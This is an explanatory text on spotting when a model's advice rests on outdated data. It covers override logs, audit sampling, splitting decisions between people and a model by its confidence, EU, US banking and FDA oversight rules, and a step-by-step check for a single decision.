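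A record of when people override the advice can show that its data is out of date before the outcome figures do. Each entry should include the advice, the age of its data, what the person did instead, and why. People should write down the reason at the time, because once they know the outcome, they may remember a better reason than the one they had. The reason should name a specific fact. If the menu of reasons includes a general option such as "professional judgment", busy staff are likely to choose it by default.

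| Reason given | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| "I have newer information than the record" | Correct the record everywhere, then check whether similar records are old |
| "I know something the model has no input for" | If these overrides usually turn out well, consider adding an input |
| "I weigh the same facts differently" | Follow up the outcomes and show staff how often they were right |
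| "The model has misread the file" | Look for a software fault that affects other cases |

The outcomes of overrides help to separate those based on "broken legs" (decisive facts the model lacks) from those based on inconsistent weighing of ordinary facts. The reasons given for overrides can also show drift. If nurses start overriding the hospital's model for heart-failure patients because "the clinic is phoning her", the hospital learns about the problem well before it has 30 days of outcomes from enough patients.

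An override log omits the cases where staff and the model made the same mistake. If staff follow the advice in 900 of 1,000 cases and it is wrong in 5% of those, they will make 45 mistakes that never appear in the log. The organisation therefore has to audit a random sample of the advice that staff followed, using up-to-date information where it can.

A small audit can be falsely reassuring. If an auditor checks 60 of the 900 cases and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 5%. If only 90 of the 900 cases used old data, a random sample of 60 would include about six of them, too few to show much about how often old data leads to mistakes. The auditor would do better to pick 30 at random from those 90 and 30 from the other 810, then weight the results as the bank did.

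The auditor must be able to get changes made. The Federal Reserve guidance recommends that banks have their models challenged by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

Logs can also distort decisions. If staff must write a paragraph to override the advice but can follow it with one click, some will follow advice they doubt. This would be less likely if staff were also asked for a reason when they follow advice based on expired data. The logged reasons would also show the auditor which cases to check first.

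### Dividing cases between people and models

Some organisations can let a model decide the cases it is sure about and give the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in a fact-checking experiment. They first measured how accurate people were at each level of confidence expressed by the model, GPT-4o. They used the results to predict the best arrangement, then tested it and four others on 2,000 new participants, who each judged 40 statements.

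In the best arrangement, the model alone decided on statements to which it gave a below 33% or above 69% chance of being true. People decided on the rest after seeing the model's figure. The table compares this arrangement with the others and with an estimate for the model alone.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's figure | 68.9% |
| People, with the model's exact figure | 72.3% |
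| People, with one of three rough figures (low, middling or high) | 72.5% |
| The model alone | 73.3% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people without its figure | 74.7% |
| The model when confident, otherwise people with its figure | 74.9% |

People add the most when the model is unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people who saw that figure were right 62% of the time, while the model could only have guessed. Letting the model decide the cases it is confident about, and people the rest, stops people from wrongly overruling it on those confident cases. This also cut people's average time per statement by more than half, mostly because they no longer looked at the cases left to the model.

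Showing people the model's figure for the uncertain cases raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. An organisation with ageing data might therefore do better to withhold the figure in those cases, since it would lose very little accuracy and get a second opinion that the model hadn't influenced.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated that people would decide 13.9% of the statements with GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. People and Sol together would be 86.7% accurate, compared with 86.4% for Sol alone, so a person's main value may be in noticing when the model has stopped being reliable.

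The experiment doesn't show whether the policy would still work with old data. The researchers removed most statements whose truth changes over time, such as those that mention someone's age. They also assumed that the model was well calibrated. They noted that a designer can recalibrate it when the data changes slowly, which is true as long as new outcomes keep coming in.

Kopanitsa found a calibration slope of 0.71 in a hospital system. If the fact-checking model's calibration slipped that far, a stated 69% would really mean about 64%. The policy would still let the model decide such a statement, although people shown a correct figure of about 65% would be right roughly 67% of the time. Recalibrating would move the thresholds, measured on the old scale, from 33% and 69% to about 27% and 76%, which would return those cases to people.

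Recalibration can't solve the problem if only some of the data is old. The route planner in the earlier example of 1,000 trips would pass an overall calibration test, so the policy would let it choose the route for every trip, including the 100 with week-old road data. Nobody would review those routes, so no reviewer could discover the mistake by disagreeing with the planner.

The policy can still work if the organisation sorts cases by the age of their data before it looks at the model's confidence. A case whose data has expired should go to someone who can get fresh information, however confident the model is. The organisation should also have people judge a random sample of the confident cases, perhaps one in 50, without seeing the model's answer. This adds little work, and a rise in disagreements between people and the model would reveal a problem that the model's confidence does not.

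### What the law asks

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the duties that matter most here don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit, public benefits and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

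From then on, the data that developers use to train and test a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act doesn't set a maximum age for this data. Developers must also tell organisations that use the system how accurate it is, how long it should last, how often it needs maintenance and, where appropriate, what input data it needs. They must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it.

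An organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it, and must monitor how it works. If the organisation controls the input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. A city that fed ten-year-old vacancy data into a high-risk dispatch tool would probably struggle to show that it met this requirement.

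The rules exempt systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore install a hiring model in November 2027, leave it unchanged for ten years and stay outside these duties while its training data aged. The employer might also have a reason not to update the model, because an update that counted as a significant change would bring it under the rules.

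US guidance for banks covers monitoring in more detail but isn't binding. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced their 2011 guidance. The new version recommends checking whether a model still performs as expected as customers, markets and the relevance of its data change. It also recommends comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes, including for models bought from outside suppliers, and warns that one problem can affect several models if they share data.

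The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. It doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. It also excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software, so it wouldn't apply if a bank used averaging like Robodebt's.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, explains when software that advises clinicians falls outside the rules for medical devices. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation. To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers specify the inputs and their required quality, which could include how old a blood test may be. It also recommends that the software point out missing, corrupted or unexpected values and identify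 its sources, for example by giving the date or version of a clinical guideline.

The FDA doesn't think software for urgent decisions can meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review and automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Such software remains a medical device, and so does software that advises patients directly. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

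Another US health rule may be weakened. A proposed rule, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would entirely remove the "model card" requirements, which make developers of certified health software give users detailed information about the predictive tools they supply. The aim is to reduce developers' costs. The requirements were still in force in January, when Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) described the plan. Without them, a hospital that wanted the information would have to ask for it, preferably before signing the contract.

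### A procedure for one decision

Someone with a single piece of advice and no drift monitor can still do most of this in a few minutes:

1. Before reading the advice, if possible, decide what you would do without it.
2. Find the fact that matters most to the advice, the one that would change your decision if it were wrong.
3. Find out when someone last observed that fact. If you can't, treat it as old.
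4. Estimate how likely it is to have changed since then, and think of any recent event that might have changed it.
5. Look for what is missing, including anything you know that the system doesn't. If you can add it, ask again.
6. Compare the harm of a mistake with the cost of a check. Check if the answer could change your decision and the source is newer than the advice.
7. If you can't check, choose an action that will do little harm if the advice is wrong, or that you can reverse.
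8. Override the advice if you are sure of a relevant fact that it doesn't take into account and that fact is enough to change the decision. Otherwise, follow it if the remaining risk is acceptable.
9. If the decision matters or will come up again, write down what you did and why, and find out what happened.

For example, a woman is about to pay £900 for a holiday she can't cancel. She would have guessed that she needs a visa, but an assistant tells her she doesn't. Its information about the country's entry rules is a year old. If such rules change for about one country in 20 each year, she has about a 5% chance of losing £900, an average loss of £45. She realises she hasn't mentioned which passport she will travel on, so she adds that and asks again. The answer is the same, but it still relies on year-old rules. She spends five minutes on the embassy's website, finds a page dated last week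 that confirms the advice, and books the holiday.
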